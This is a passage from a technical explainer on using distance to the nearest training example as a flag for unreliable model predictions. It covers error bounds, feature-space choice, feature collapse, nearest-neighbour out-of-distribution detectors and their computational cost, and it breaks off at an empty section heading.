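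In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) build networks whose error bounds grow with the distance to the nearest training data, but their guarantee also assumes that the Lipschitz constant is known. Their earlier method used rules of thumb to divide the constant within the network, and its supposedly worst-case bounds failed in up to 8.2% of cases. The new method eliminated those failures.

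*Certified Feedforward Tracking for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) studies control systems that must follow a reference signal. For one of its models, a single constant for the whole space made the bound too conservative, so it uses a local constant near the reference signal. Estimating the true system's constant from data can also fail, and the final guarantee must include the probability of that failure.

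A flag that only ranks inputs doesn't need an estimate of the constant $L$, but converting a radius into an error in the units of the prediction requires one.

### Noise, jumps and classes

Noise in the training outcomes puts a floor under the error that no amount of nearby data removes for a model that copies. Huang and colleagues show this with a second bound. Suppose each recorded outcome is the true average plus random noise with mean zero and variance of at most $v$. Copying the nearest outcome then makes two errors, the difference between the true averages at the two inputs and the noise in the copied value. Because the noise averages to zero, the squares of the two simply add:

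$$\text{expected squared error} \ \le\ L^2\rho^2 + v.$$

If the patients' scores had noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit on the typical (root-mean-square) error would be 0.3 at a radius of zero, 0.76 at age 100 and 2.12 at age 40. These limits apply to predictions of the true average. The error in predicting one patient's outcome also includes that patient's own noise.

Noise also makes $L$ harder to estimate. If two patients of the same age have different recorded scores, the slope between them is infinite, and Knuth and colleagues warn that their estimate of $L$ may have no upper limit in such a case.

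No finite $L$ exists if the quantity being predicted jumps. For example, if a hospital's charges change abruptly at age 65, two patients born a day apart can receive very different bills.

In classification, the true label jumps at class boundaries, but the radius can still rule out errors if inputs of different classes are always at least some distance $s$ apart. An input whose radius is below $s$ must have the same class as its nearest training example, so copying that example's class is always correct. When the radius is $s$ or more, there is no such guarantee, but the prediction may still be correct. For example, if everyone between the ages of 5 and 90 responds to treatment A, flagging a prediction of A for the 40-year-old would be a false alarm.

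### A test on gene experiments

Huang and colleagues apply the radius to predictions of the results of an expensive kind of experiment. Biologists change the activity of one gene, the target, and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes responds. They can't test every target, so models predict the response to an untested target from a numerical description of its protein. The radius is the distance from that description to the nearest description in the training set.

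The benchmark includes the copying model from the guarantee. For each untested target, Huang and colleagues took the 100 genes with the strongest measured response and counted how often each model predicted the right direction of change. The table compares copying with always predicting the average training response and with *kernel ridge regression*, which fits a smooth function to all the training examples. Always predicting zero scores 50%.

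| Data set | Average response | Copying the nearest target | Kernel ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPE1 | 79.4% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| K562 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 64.3% |
| Norman | 77.0% | 71.1% | 78.4% |

Copying did worse than predicting the average response on all three data sets, although no method has a better worst-case guarantee. One likely reason is that copying reproduces all the noise in a single measured response, while averaging cancels most of it. Another is that proteins with similar descriptions can produce very different responses, which makes $L$ large.

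Kernel ridge regression clearly beat the average response only on RPE1. Huang and colleagues repeated that comparison with smaller training sets, keeping the test targets fixed. The advantage was 0.01 percentage points with 10% of the 871 training targets, 1.33 points with 25%, and 2.38 points with all of them.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on how well the training data cover the space rather than on the number of examples, but their experiment varied the number of examples. If the descriptions stay fixed, adding examples can't increase any radius, and it also averages out noise and gives the model more data to fit. A more direct test would have compared test targets with small and large radii under the same training set. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they never estimated $L$ or measured the radii, so the bound remains qualitative.

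### From the worst case to the typical error

In *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*, Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet (2025) use distance to estimate a typical error instead of a worst case. They work on *Bayesian optimisation*, in which a program looks for the best design by repeatedly choosing which one to test next. The program needs a prediction and an uncertainty for each untested design. Gaussian processes provide both, but they become slow with many thousands of past tests.

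Their replacement, *epistemic nearest neighbours*, treats each of the $K$ nearest past results as a separate estimate of the new one. The variance of each estimate is the noise variance $s^2$ plus a constant $c$ times the squared distance $d_i^2$. The prediction is an average that gives more weight to estimates with less variance, and its own variance is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/(s^2 + c\,d_i^2)}.$$

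With one neighbour and no noise, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{c}\,\rho$. This has the same form as the guarantee $L\rho$, but Bafna and colleagues choose $c$ to match typical errors. They predict past results from the others and pick the $c$ that makes the observed errors most probable. A Gaussian process's variance is also proportional to the squared radius at short distances, but it levels off far from the data, while $c\rho^2$ keeps growing.

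If we apply the method to the four patients, with all of them as neighbours and no noise, $\sqrt{c}$ is 0.048. The standard deviation is 0.89 at age 40, where the prediction is wrong by 0.88, and 0.43 at age 100, where the prediction is wrong by 0.73. These estimates are much more informative than a limit of 2.1, but they don't guarantee a limit on the error, which at age 100 is 1.7 standard deviations.

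The method's weak point for detecting gaps is that Bafna and colleagues assume, for convenience, that the neighbours are independent. Suppose the ten nearest patients to the 40-year-old were all aged 10. With $K = 10$, the value they use throughout, the formula would give the same standard deviation as a single patient 9.5 years away, but the other nine 10-year-olds add almost no information about age 40 to what the first provides. The method can therefore be overconfident in a gap next to a dense cluster, where the plain radius would still be 30 years.

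Bafna and colleagues report that, with up to 50,000 past results, their optimiser chose new designs 10 to 100 times faster than a leading Gaussian process method and found designs of similar quality. This shows that the uncertainty estimates are good enough to guide a search, but not that the standard deviations are accurate inside gaps.

### Keeping a robot or a search close to its data

A system that chooses its own inputs can avoid large radii altogether. Knuth and colleagues do this for robots. Their model predicts a robot's next state from its current state and a command, and they bound the model's error over a whole region by

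$$\varepsilon = L_{f-g}\,b + e,$$

where $L_{f-g}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between truth and model, $b$ is the largest empty-ball radius anywhere in the region, and $e$ is the largest training error there. The region consists of balls of radius $r$ around training examples. The planner only accepts steps that stay within $r - \varepsilon$ of an example. The real robot can end up at most ε from the predicted state, so it is still within $r$ of the data.

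Knuth and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignores the distance to the data. In both cases a feedback controller corrected the robot's course at every step. The table gives the largest deviation from the planned path in simulation.

| System | Guaranteed limit | Planner that stays near the data | Planner that ignores distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
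| Quadrotor drone | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The limit held in every case and was tight for the test system. The second planner skipped a check that the controller could correct the robot's course, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance. Planning a path near the data wasn't always enough. Without feedback, the two-dimensional system drifted out of the trusted region and ended an average of 12.8 from its planned path, slightly worse than the 10.4 for the planner that ignored distance. The distance check has to apply to the inputs the model actually receives, which may differ from the planned ones.

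Chemists use a similar rule with a threshold that changes as data accumulate. To estimate how fast a reaction runs, they look for the energy barrier between two arrangements of atoms. Each exact energy calculation takes a lot of computation, so they fit a Gaussian process to the calculations made so far and use it to guide the search. Goswami and Jónsson (2025), in *Adaptive Pruning for Increased Robustness and Reduced Computational Overhead*, report that such searches can fail when they move too far into regions that the model represents poorly.

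Goswami (2025), in *Efficient Exploration of Chemical Kinetics*, describes the safeguard in detail. The program accepts a step only if its distance to the nearest calculated arrangement is within a *trust radius*. After $N$ calculations, this is the smaller of a fixed ceiling, which depends on the number of atoms, and

$$T_{\min} + \Delta T\,(1 - e^{-kN}),$$

which starts near $T_{\min}$ and levels off at $T_{\min} + \Delta T$. If a step goes too far, the program rejects it, runs an exact calculation at that very point and adds the result to the training data, which reduces the radius there to zero. The formula is a rule of thumb and doesn't come from an estimate of $L$. A growing threshold does fit the error bound if new data bring the model closer to the truth and so reduce $L_{f-g}$.

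On 238 test reactions, the new method needed a median of 28 exact calculations, compared with 30 for an earlier Gaussian process method with a fixed distance limit and 254 for a search without a model. Most of the saving therefore came from using a model. The new method also changed how the model selects its data and limited one of its parameters, so we can't tell from these results how much the adaptive radius contributed.

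Four searches failed because they started from arrangements in which some atoms were unphysically close together or in the wrong place. The model learned from the extreme forces there and sent the searches in the wrong direction. All four succeeded when Goswami started them from sensible arrangements. So a small distance to the training data is reassuring only if the data are sound.

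## Choosing the space in which distance is measured

The empty-ball radius depends on how we turn inputs into points. In a good space, inputs that lie close together have similar correct answers, which keeps $L$ small in the error bound $(L + M)\rho$. If two inputs with different correct answers land on the same point, no finite $L$ exists, so a small radius there does not bound the error.

### A change of units can reverse the ranking

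Suppose a model uses age and household income, and the training set contains two patients: a 42-year-old with an income of $53,000 and a 75-year-old with an income of $50,500. The table gives the distances for two new patients, with income measured first in dollars and then in thousands of dollars.

| New patient | Unit of income | Distance to the 42-year-old | Distance to the 75-year-old | Radius |
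|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40, income 50,000 | dollars | 3,000 | 501 | 501 |
| Age 40, income 50,000 | thousands | 3.6 | 35.0 | 3.6 |
| Age 20, income 50,400 | dollars | 2,600 | 114 | 114 |
| Age 20, income 50,400 | thousands | 22.2 | 55.0 | 22.2 |

When money is measured in dollars, the 40-year-old's nearest example is the 75-year-old, because a difference of 35 years counts no more than a difference of 35 dollars. When it is measured in thousands of dollars, the nearest example is the 42-year-old. The ranking of the new patients also reverses, so which of them is flagged first depends on the unit.

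The usual remedy is to *standardise* each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over the training set. The distance then no longer depends on the units. But a difference of one standard deviation in income now counts as much as one in age, even if income is unrelated to the outcome.

A wide gap also inflates the standard deviation. The standard deviation for the four patients aged 5, 10, 80 and 90 is 39 years, so the 40-year-old's radius of 30 years is 0.77 standard deviations, which would be unremarkable in most variables. Within the two age groups the standard deviations are only 2.5 and 5 years, so the same radius is 12 standard deviations for the younger group and 6 for the older.

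Most work on images measures distance in the model's feature space, because distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images' content is, and changing the units does little to fix this. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values, although the content stays the same.

### Nearest neighbours in feature space

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set out the version that later papers use as a baseline:

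1. Run every training image through the trained network, take the features from the last hidden layer, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the results.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute its k-th neighbour distance to the stored vectors, with k chosen on validation data.
4. Flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

Setting the threshold requires no out-of-distribution examples. Sun and colleagues compared this method with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance to the mean of a class, scaled by the spread of the data in each direction. That approach assumes the features of each class follow a single bell-shaped distribution, but a statistical test rejected this assumption.

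They also compared two ways of training the network. *Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. *Supervised contrastive* training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives the average FPR95, the share of out-of-distribution images that each detector missed. These images came from five collections for CIFAR-10, including house numbers, textures and scenes, and from four for ImageNet.

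| Detector | Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | cross-entropy | 57.67% | 66.95% |
| Mahalanobis distance | cross-entropy | 37.94% | 87.43% |
| k-th neighbour distance | cross-entropy | 29.15% | 54.68% |
| Mahalanobis distance (SSD+) | contrastive | 16.52% | 63.24% |
| k-th neighbour distance | contrastive | 11.07% | 38.47% |

The neighbour distance missed the fewest unfamiliar images on average in each comparison, but with ordinary classifier features it still missed more than a quarter of them on CIFAR-10 and more than half on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues concluded that simply measuring the neighbour distance in a standard classifier's features doesn't work well.

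Contrastive training was probably not the only cause of the improvement on CIFAR-10, because the contrastive network was trained for 500 passes through the data and the cross-entropy network for only 100. Results also differed widely between the five collections, which the averages don't show. With cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the neighbour distance on three of them. It missed 9% of the house numbers, while the neighbour distance missed 28%, but it missed 84% of the scenes, while the neighbour distance missed 48%.

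### Scaling features to unit length

Dividing each feature vector by its length puts every point on a sphere of radius 1. If θ is the angle between two such vectors $u$ and $v$, then

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so the distance depends only on direction and can't exceed 2.

In Sun and colleagues' contrastive ImageNet model, this step lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points, from about 99.5% to 38.47%. A random score would have given 95%.

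The distance between two feature vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions, which can make an unfamiliar image look familiar. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose a familiar image and its nearest training example both have feature vectors of length 20, at an angle of 40°. The distance between them is 13.7. An unfamiliar image has a vector of length 5, and its nearest example has one of length 10, at an angle of 60°. The distance between them is only 8.7, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar. If every vector is first scaled to length 1, the distances become 0.68 for the familiar image and 1.00 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar image is correctly ranked as closer to the training data.

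Scaling discards the length, which by the same observation is a sign of familiarity, but a detector can still use the length as a separate signal.

### Whitened and projected features

*Whitening* rotates the features so that they are uncorrelated, then scales each direction to a variance of one. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An input displaced by 1 in the second direction hardly stands out in the original space, but whitening increases that displacement to 10. Distance in the whitened space is the Mahalanobis distance with a single covariance matrix for all the data.

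Whitening also magnifies noise in directions where the training features barely vary. Engineers limit this by adding a constant to every variance before dividing. If that constant is 1, the displacement of 10 standard deviations shrinks to about 1.

Yousefzadeh measures the empty-ball radius in a different space, obtained by *singular value decomposition* (SVD). The model computes its class scores from the feature vector $x$ as $Wx + b$. The SVD factors the weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations (possibly with a reflection) and $\Sigma$ only stretches, and the new coordinates are $V^T x$. When there are more features than classes, the coordinates beyond the number of classes don't affect the scores, and Yousefzadeh drops them. For a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, this reduces 1,536 features to 1,000 coordinates.

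In a test on CIFAR-10, Yousefzadeh assigned each image to the class with the nearest convex hull. Accuracy was 94.40% in the projected space and 94.35% in the original one, a difference of five images in 10,000. Yousefzadeh attributes the improvement to the rotation and scaling of the SVD, but $V^T$ doesn't scale anything, and a rotation leaves all distances unchanged. In exact arithmetic, only dropping coordinates can change distances, and it can only reduce them.

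Dropping the coordinates that don't affect the class scores makes sense if the flag should react only to changes that could alter those scores. The projection also saves computation, since with ten classes and 512 features it removes at least 502 coordinates. But an unfamiliar input may differ from the training data mainly in the dropped coordinates, in which case the radius could fail to reveal it.

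### Feature collapse

Training can remove such differences before anyone chooses a projection. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes *feature collapse*, in which the network maps some out-of-distribution inputs onto the features of familiar ones and makes overconfident predictions for them.

For example, suppose every training patient weighs between 60 and 80 kg, and age alone predicts their response to treatment. A network can fit these data with a single feature equal to age. A new patient aged 80 who weighs 150 kg has the same feature value as an 80-year-old in the training set, so the radius is zero despite the difference in weight. If weight affects the response at 150 kg, the prediction can be badly wrong without being flagged.

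Whitening may help separate two inputs whose features differ slightly, but no rescaling can separate inputs whose features are identical. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) suggests that feature collapse may explain why earlier methods based on feature distance or density estimated uncertainty less well than deep ensembles.

### Networks that preserve distances

One remedy is to train the network so that inputs that are far apart keep different features. The *bi-Lipschitz* condition requires constants $a$ and $b$, both positive, such that for any two inputs the feature map $h$ satisfies

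$$a\|x - x'\| \ \le\ \|h(x) - h(x')\| \ \le\ b\|x - x'\|.$$

The lower limit rules out complete collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. If the radius in the input space is ρ, then in feature space every training example is at least $a\rho$ away, and the example nearest in the input space is at most $b\rho$ away. The feature-space radius is therefore between $a\rho$ and $b\rho$.

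A common way to meet the condition combines two techniques. A *residual connection* adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x + g(x)$. *Spectral normalisation* rescales a weight matrix so that it stretches no vector by more than a chosen factor, which limits how fast $g$ can change. If $g$ changes by at most $c < 1$ per unit of distance, it can add or cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the distance between two inputs, so the layer multiplies that distance by between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. Over ten layers with $c = 0.5$, the guaranteed range is from about 0.001 to 58, which allows distances to shrink a thousandfold, although the network may preserve them much better.

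The best-known method of this kind is SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which adds an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that SNGP constrains only the convolutions, the layers that scan an image for patterns. Batch normalisation, which rescales features between layers, can also stretch distances, so the paper extends the constraint to it. This method gave close to ideal uncertainty on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points.

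An older alternative, the *gradient penalty*, adds a term to the loss that penalises features for changing too fast or too slowly as the input changes. *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) prefers spectral normalisation because it needs less memory and computation. Both methods constrain the network during training, so neither can be applied to a finished model. Both also require a choice of input distance, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable one is hard to find for high-dimensional data. A network that preserves pixel-wise distances between images also inherits the flaws of those distances.

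Later results are mixed. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce feature collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Additionally training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping more information could also hurt performance. For example, a network trained on plain handwritten digits did worse on coloured digits when it was forced to encode colour.

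*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that small Lipschitz constants make collapse worse. It relies on a theorem that the output of a slowly changing function of random inputs stays close to its mean. This is weak evidence for collapse, because what matters is how much some distances shrink relative to others. If we divide every feature by ten, the Lipschitz constant also falls to a tenth and the features crowd together, but every neighbour stays in the same order and a recalibrated threshold flags the same inputs.

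### Models trained on a single kind of image

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) study collapse in classifiers whose training images all come from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Properties shared by all the images, such as the stain or the sensor, don't help tell the classes apart, so training tends to suppress them. A ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue had 2,048 features but effectively varied in only about five directions. If a model trained on tissue receives a satellite picture, the features that would reveal the difference may barely vary.

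Their theorem splits each feature vector into a part inside the *class subspace*, the few directions that separate the classes, and a remainder. Suppose the remainders have an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$ for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose also that we can pair unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones so that the average distance between paired inputs, measured within the class subspace, is at most ε.

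1. When a point moves, its neighbour distance changes by at most the distance it moved.
2. Going from one member of a pair to the other covers an average of at most ε inside the class subspace and at most τ for each remainder.
3. The neighbour distances of familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore differ by at most $\varepsilon + 2\tau$ on average.

Yang and colleagues print $4\tau^2$ where this argument gives $2\tau$, but their version can't be right. Suppose ε = 0, each class has collapsed to a single point, familiar inputs land on those points, and unfamiliar ones land 0.1 away in the remainder. The neighbour distances are then 0 and 0.1, but the printed limit is 0.04.

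In the same example, the difference is small, but every unfamiliar input has a larger distance than every familiar one, so the AUROC is 1. Detection fails only if the familiar distances vary enough to hide the difference. Yang and colleagues present the theorem as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that the limit is tight. Although the signal had shrunk, they found that remainders were still larger on average for unfamiliar inputs in 38 of 40 tests.

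They tested detectors on eight single-domain data sets, using images from other domains and from classes held out of training. The table gives the average false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues call this FPR@95, but it reverses the roles of familiar and unfamiliar images in Sun and colleagues' measure, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

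| Features | Detector | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | k-th neighbour distance | 34.98% | 70.28% |
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | Mahalanobis distance | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | k-th neighbour distance | 44.39% | 64.68% |
| ResNet-50, teacher-guided | k-th neighbour distance | 22.71% | 68.39% |
| DINOv2, not retrained | Mahalanobis distance | 1.09% | 81.21% |

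DINOv2 is a general image model trained on many kinds of pictures without class labels. Its features picked out images from other domains almost perfectly but did worst on held-out classes, which look much like the familiar ones. In *teacher-guided training*, Yang and colleagues remove from DINOv2's features the directions that separate the classes, then train the ResNet-50 to predict both the class and what is left of the features. The deployed model does not need DINOv2. The method helped mainly in detecting images from other domains.

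The degree of collapse doesn't explain where the neighbour distance fails. The colon and clothing data showed the most severe collapse relative to the number of classes, yet their false-alarm rates for other domains were only 13% and 15%, compared with 63% for food photographs. The colon and clothing classifiers were at least 98% accurate and the food classifier only 53%, so poor features may matter as much as collapsed ones.

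### Does tightening the classes help or hurt?

Sun and colleagues regard compact classes as a key to detection with neighbour distances. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that detection got worse with *CenterLoss*, an extra training term that pulls each feature vector towards the mean of its class. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss and tested detection on house numbers, 50 unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, and random noise. CenterLoss raised classification accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

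This comparison rests on one training run of each version. Over five runs with CenterLoss, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 and ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448. If the other version varies as much, the difference of 0.0117 is about what chance alone would produce. The drop on CIFAR-100, from 0.9079 to 0.8955, is less likely to be due to chance because it is about three times the standard deviation between runs, but the version without CenterLoss was again trained only once.

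Ray also didn't test the neighbour distance with and without CenterLoss. A small network computes the score from the Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the class means and the spread of the predicted probabilities. Ray trained this network on house numbers and noise, two of the three kinds of image in the test, but not on the test images. One of Ray's explanations is that very tight classes make estimates of their spread unstable, which would harm the Mahalanobis distance but not the plain neighbour distance. The other is that tightening the classes leaves less room between them for unfamiliar inputs to stand out, which would harm both distances.

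The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they used different detectors and because CenterLoss only pulls each class together, while contrastive training also pushes the classes apart. The contrastive row in Yang and colleagues' table conflicts more directly with Sun and colleagues' advice, because it uses the neighbour distance. With contrastive training, that distance became worse for detecting inputs from other domains and better for detecting inputs from held-out classes. Compact features may help when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training images and hurt when they differ in ways that training has taught the network to ignore.

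An engineer with a finished model can compare unit-length, whitened and earlier-layer features without retraining, ideally by testing them on both kinds of unfamiliar input. Ray's results give some support for adding an earlier layer, which retains more of an image's texture. With CenterLoss in both versions, adding an earlier layer raised the average AUROC from 0.9270 to 0.9366, again in a single run.

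## Computing the radius, and its variants

Once an engineer has chosen the space, computing the radius takes five steps:

1. Run every training example through the model once, apply any scaling, and store the resulting vectors with an identifier for each example.
2. Build an index, a data structure that speeds up the search. For a small training set, a plain list is enough.
3. Turn each new input into a vector in exactly the same way.
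4. Find the closest stored vector.
5. Return the distance and the example found.

The nearest training example helps explain the flag. For the 40-year-old, "the nearest training patient is 10 years old" is more useful to a doctor than a radius of 30 alone. With images, a reviewer can compare the input and its neighbour side by side. If the distance is tiny but the two pictures look nothing alike, feature collapse is a likely cause.

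### What an exact search costs

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. At four bytes per number, the vectors take up about 3.9 GB.

An exact search computes the distance to every vector. Each distance takes 768 subtractions, 768 multiplications and 767 additions, so one input requires about 2.9 billion operations. The program can compare squared distances and take one square root at the end. It must also read all 3.9 GB from memory, although several inputs can share one pass. Storing each number in two bytes instead of four cuts the memory in half.

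### Approximate search and subsampling

An *approximate search* examines only some of the vectors. A common index, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each vector to some of its neighbours. The search starts at one vector and follows links to vectors closer to the input until no link leads closer. Sparse upper layers with longer links help it reach the right region quickly. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors, but the search may miss the closest vector.

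*Subsampling* stores only a random part of the training set. Like approximate search, it can overstate the radius but never understate it, because the program measures the distance to a real training example, which can't be closer than the nearest one. At a fixed threshold, both methods can therefore add false alarms but never accept an input the exact radius would have flagged.

This no longer holds if the engineer raises the threshold to compensate for the larger distances. Some indexes also compress the vectors, which can make the computed distance too small, so the program should recompute the final distance from the original vectors.

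Subsampling is particularly risky for small clusters. If an engineer keeps a random 1% of the training set, a cluster of 20 examples has a $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, chance of disappearing. The flag would then treat the cluster's region as a gap in the training data.

### Measured overheads

*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbour distances to correct rotated or distorted inputs. The method tries many corrections and keeps the one that brings the input closest to the training data, which requires dozens of neighbour searches per input. The table compares its overheads with those from two other works. The hardware differed, so only the two times within a row are comparable.

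| Measurement | Time per input without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet, all training images | 7.04 ms | 10.31 ms |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet, 1% of training images | 7.04 ms | 7.04 ms |
| *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, ImageNet, approximate search | 50 ms | 53 ms |
| Lindner and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.89 ms | 1.12 ms |
| Lindner and colleagues, 3D shapes | 35.8 ms | 37.3 ms |

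In Lindner and colleagues' tests, the search added about 26% to the time of the small, fast digit model but 4% to that of the slower model for 3D shapes. The stored vectors can also take up far more memory than the model. For the handwritten digits, they increased the total from 18.7 to 229.7 MB. Faiss, a popular library for fast neighbour search, didn't speed up the search on the digits, and Lindner and colleagues suggest subsampling for larger data sets.

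In the approximate search on ImageNet, 50 of the 53 milliseconds went into computing the vector. A classifier that uses its own features has already done this work. But *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* takes its vectors from a separate image model, so adding its flag to an existing classifier costs the full 53 milliseconds. Preparing the training vectors one by one at 50 milliseconds each takes about 18 hours. (The paper prints 39 hours, which doesn't match its own time per image.)

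With 1% of the training images and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, Sun and colleagues' detector missed 54.3% of unfamiliar images, compared with 54.7% for the full set. A ball that contains 1,000 training examples contains about 10 from a 1% sample, so the distances hardly changed. With the smaller k, however, a distance could be smaller than the original, so the guarantee against extra misses no longer applied.

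Some applications only need to know whether any example lies within a fixed distance of the input. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) uses such a test for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. If no stored example is within the chosen distance of a question, the test flags it as out-of-distribution. The test takes less than a millisecond once the question's vector is available, while a large language model takes several seconds to make the same judgement.

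### One neighbour is fragile, but too many hide small clusters

A single bad record can hide a gap in the training data. Suppose a clerk adds a 4-year-old to the four training patients but types the age as 40. The radius for a real 40-year-old falls from 30 to 0, although the model has learned nothing about people of that age. A wrong label can do similar harm. If a satellite picture labelled "tumour" ends up in a set of tissue slides, similar satellite pictures will have a small radius, although the only answer the model has learned for them is wrong.

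Using the second-nearest neighbour solves the clerk's problem, because the 40-year-old's distance is 30 again. In general, with $s < k$ stray examples, at least $k - s$ of the $k$ nearest neighbours are genuine. The $k$-th neighbour distance is then at least as large as the $(k - s)$-th neighbour distance in the clean data, which is never smaller than the clean empty-ball radius.

But a larger k causes false alarms in small clusters. With k = 3 and the original four patients, the 8-year-old's distance is 72 years, because the training set has only two children and the third neighbour is 80 years old.

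The same problem can affect a whole class. Suppose an X-ray classifier was trained on thousands of images of common conditions and 20 of a rare one. The rare images are all within 0.1 of their cluster's centre, and every other training image is at least 0.8 from that centre. The classifier recognises the rare condition reliably, and the flag's threshold is 0.4.

A new image within 0.1 of the centre has 20 neighbours within 0.2, but its 21st nearest neighbour is at least 0.7 away. With k = 50, the distance to the kth neighbour is therefore at least 0.7, and the flag rejects every image in the cluster, including exact copies of training images. With any k up to 20, the flag would accept them all.

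Engineers usually choose k using validation data. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and selected 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Each class has 5,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100, more than the chosen k in both cases. ImageNet classes average about 1,280 images, but some have fewer than 1,000. The same values of k could fail badly on data with much rarer classes. The average distance to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as the distance to the k-th.

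*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* chose much smaller neighbour counts. Its method accepts a prediction if at least $N$ training images are within a distance $L$ of the input, which is the same as requiring the $N$-th neighbour distance to be at most $L$. For each $N$, it varied $L$ to change the share of inputs accepted, and measured the accuracy of the accepted predictions at each share. It then chose the $N$ with the highest accuracy averaged over those shares. This was $N = 1$ for most of the models that supplied the vectors, and never more than 60.

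The two works' different aims may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues wanted to detect unfamiliar images, while the goal of *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* was to accept correct predictions. The works also used different features. It therefore makes sense to choose k for the task and keep it below the size of the smallest group that the model handles well. If that group has 20 examples, k = 5 leaves some margin and tolerates four stray examples.

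### Letting the centre move

Yousefzadeh centres the ball on the input. We could instead look for the largest empty ball that contains the input, wherever the ball's centre lies, which describes the whole gap around the input. We can call this ball's radius the *shifted radius*. For the four patients aged 5, 10, 80 and 90, the shifted and ordinary radii compare as follows.

| New patient's age | Centred radius | Shifted radius |
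|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 35 |
| 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | unlimited |

The 12-year-old is only two years older than a training patient but has the same shifted radius as the 40-year-old, because both are in the gap between 10 and 80. Flagging the 12-year-old would probably be a false alarm. In the risk-score example, where the true score changes by at most 0.07 per year, copying the 10-year-old's score gives an error of at most 0.14.

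The shifted radius is unlimited for every input strictly outside the convex hull:

1. For such an input $x$, there is a direction in which $x$ lies further out than every training example, by at least some $h > 0$.
2. Place the centre a distance $t$ beyond $x$ in that direction. Every training example is then at least $t + h$ from the centre.
3. The ball of radius $t + h$ around this centre contains $x$ and has no training example in its interior. Since $t$ can be as large as we like, so can the ball.

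Strictly inside the hull, the shifted radius is finite:

1. A small ball of some radius $r > 0$ around $x$ fits inside the hull. In whichever direction we move the centre, at least one training example therefore lies at least $r$ further in that direction than $x$ does.
2. Let $D$ be the distance from $x$ to the farthest training example. If the centre is a distance $t$ from $x$, its squared distance to the example from step 1 is at most $D^2 - 2rt + t^2$.
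3. A ball that contains $x$ has a radius of at least $t$. It can be empty only if $D^2 - 2rt + t^2 \ge t^2$, so $t$ is at most $D^2/2r$.
4. The radius can't exceed the distance from the centre to that example, which is at most $t + D$, so it is finite too.

In a typical feature space, almost every input is outside the hull, so almost every shifted radius would be unlimited. This makes the shifted radius a poor flag for unreliable predictions. Empty balls with a free centre are more useful for finding gaps in a data set before deployment.

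### Finding gaps with triangles and boxes

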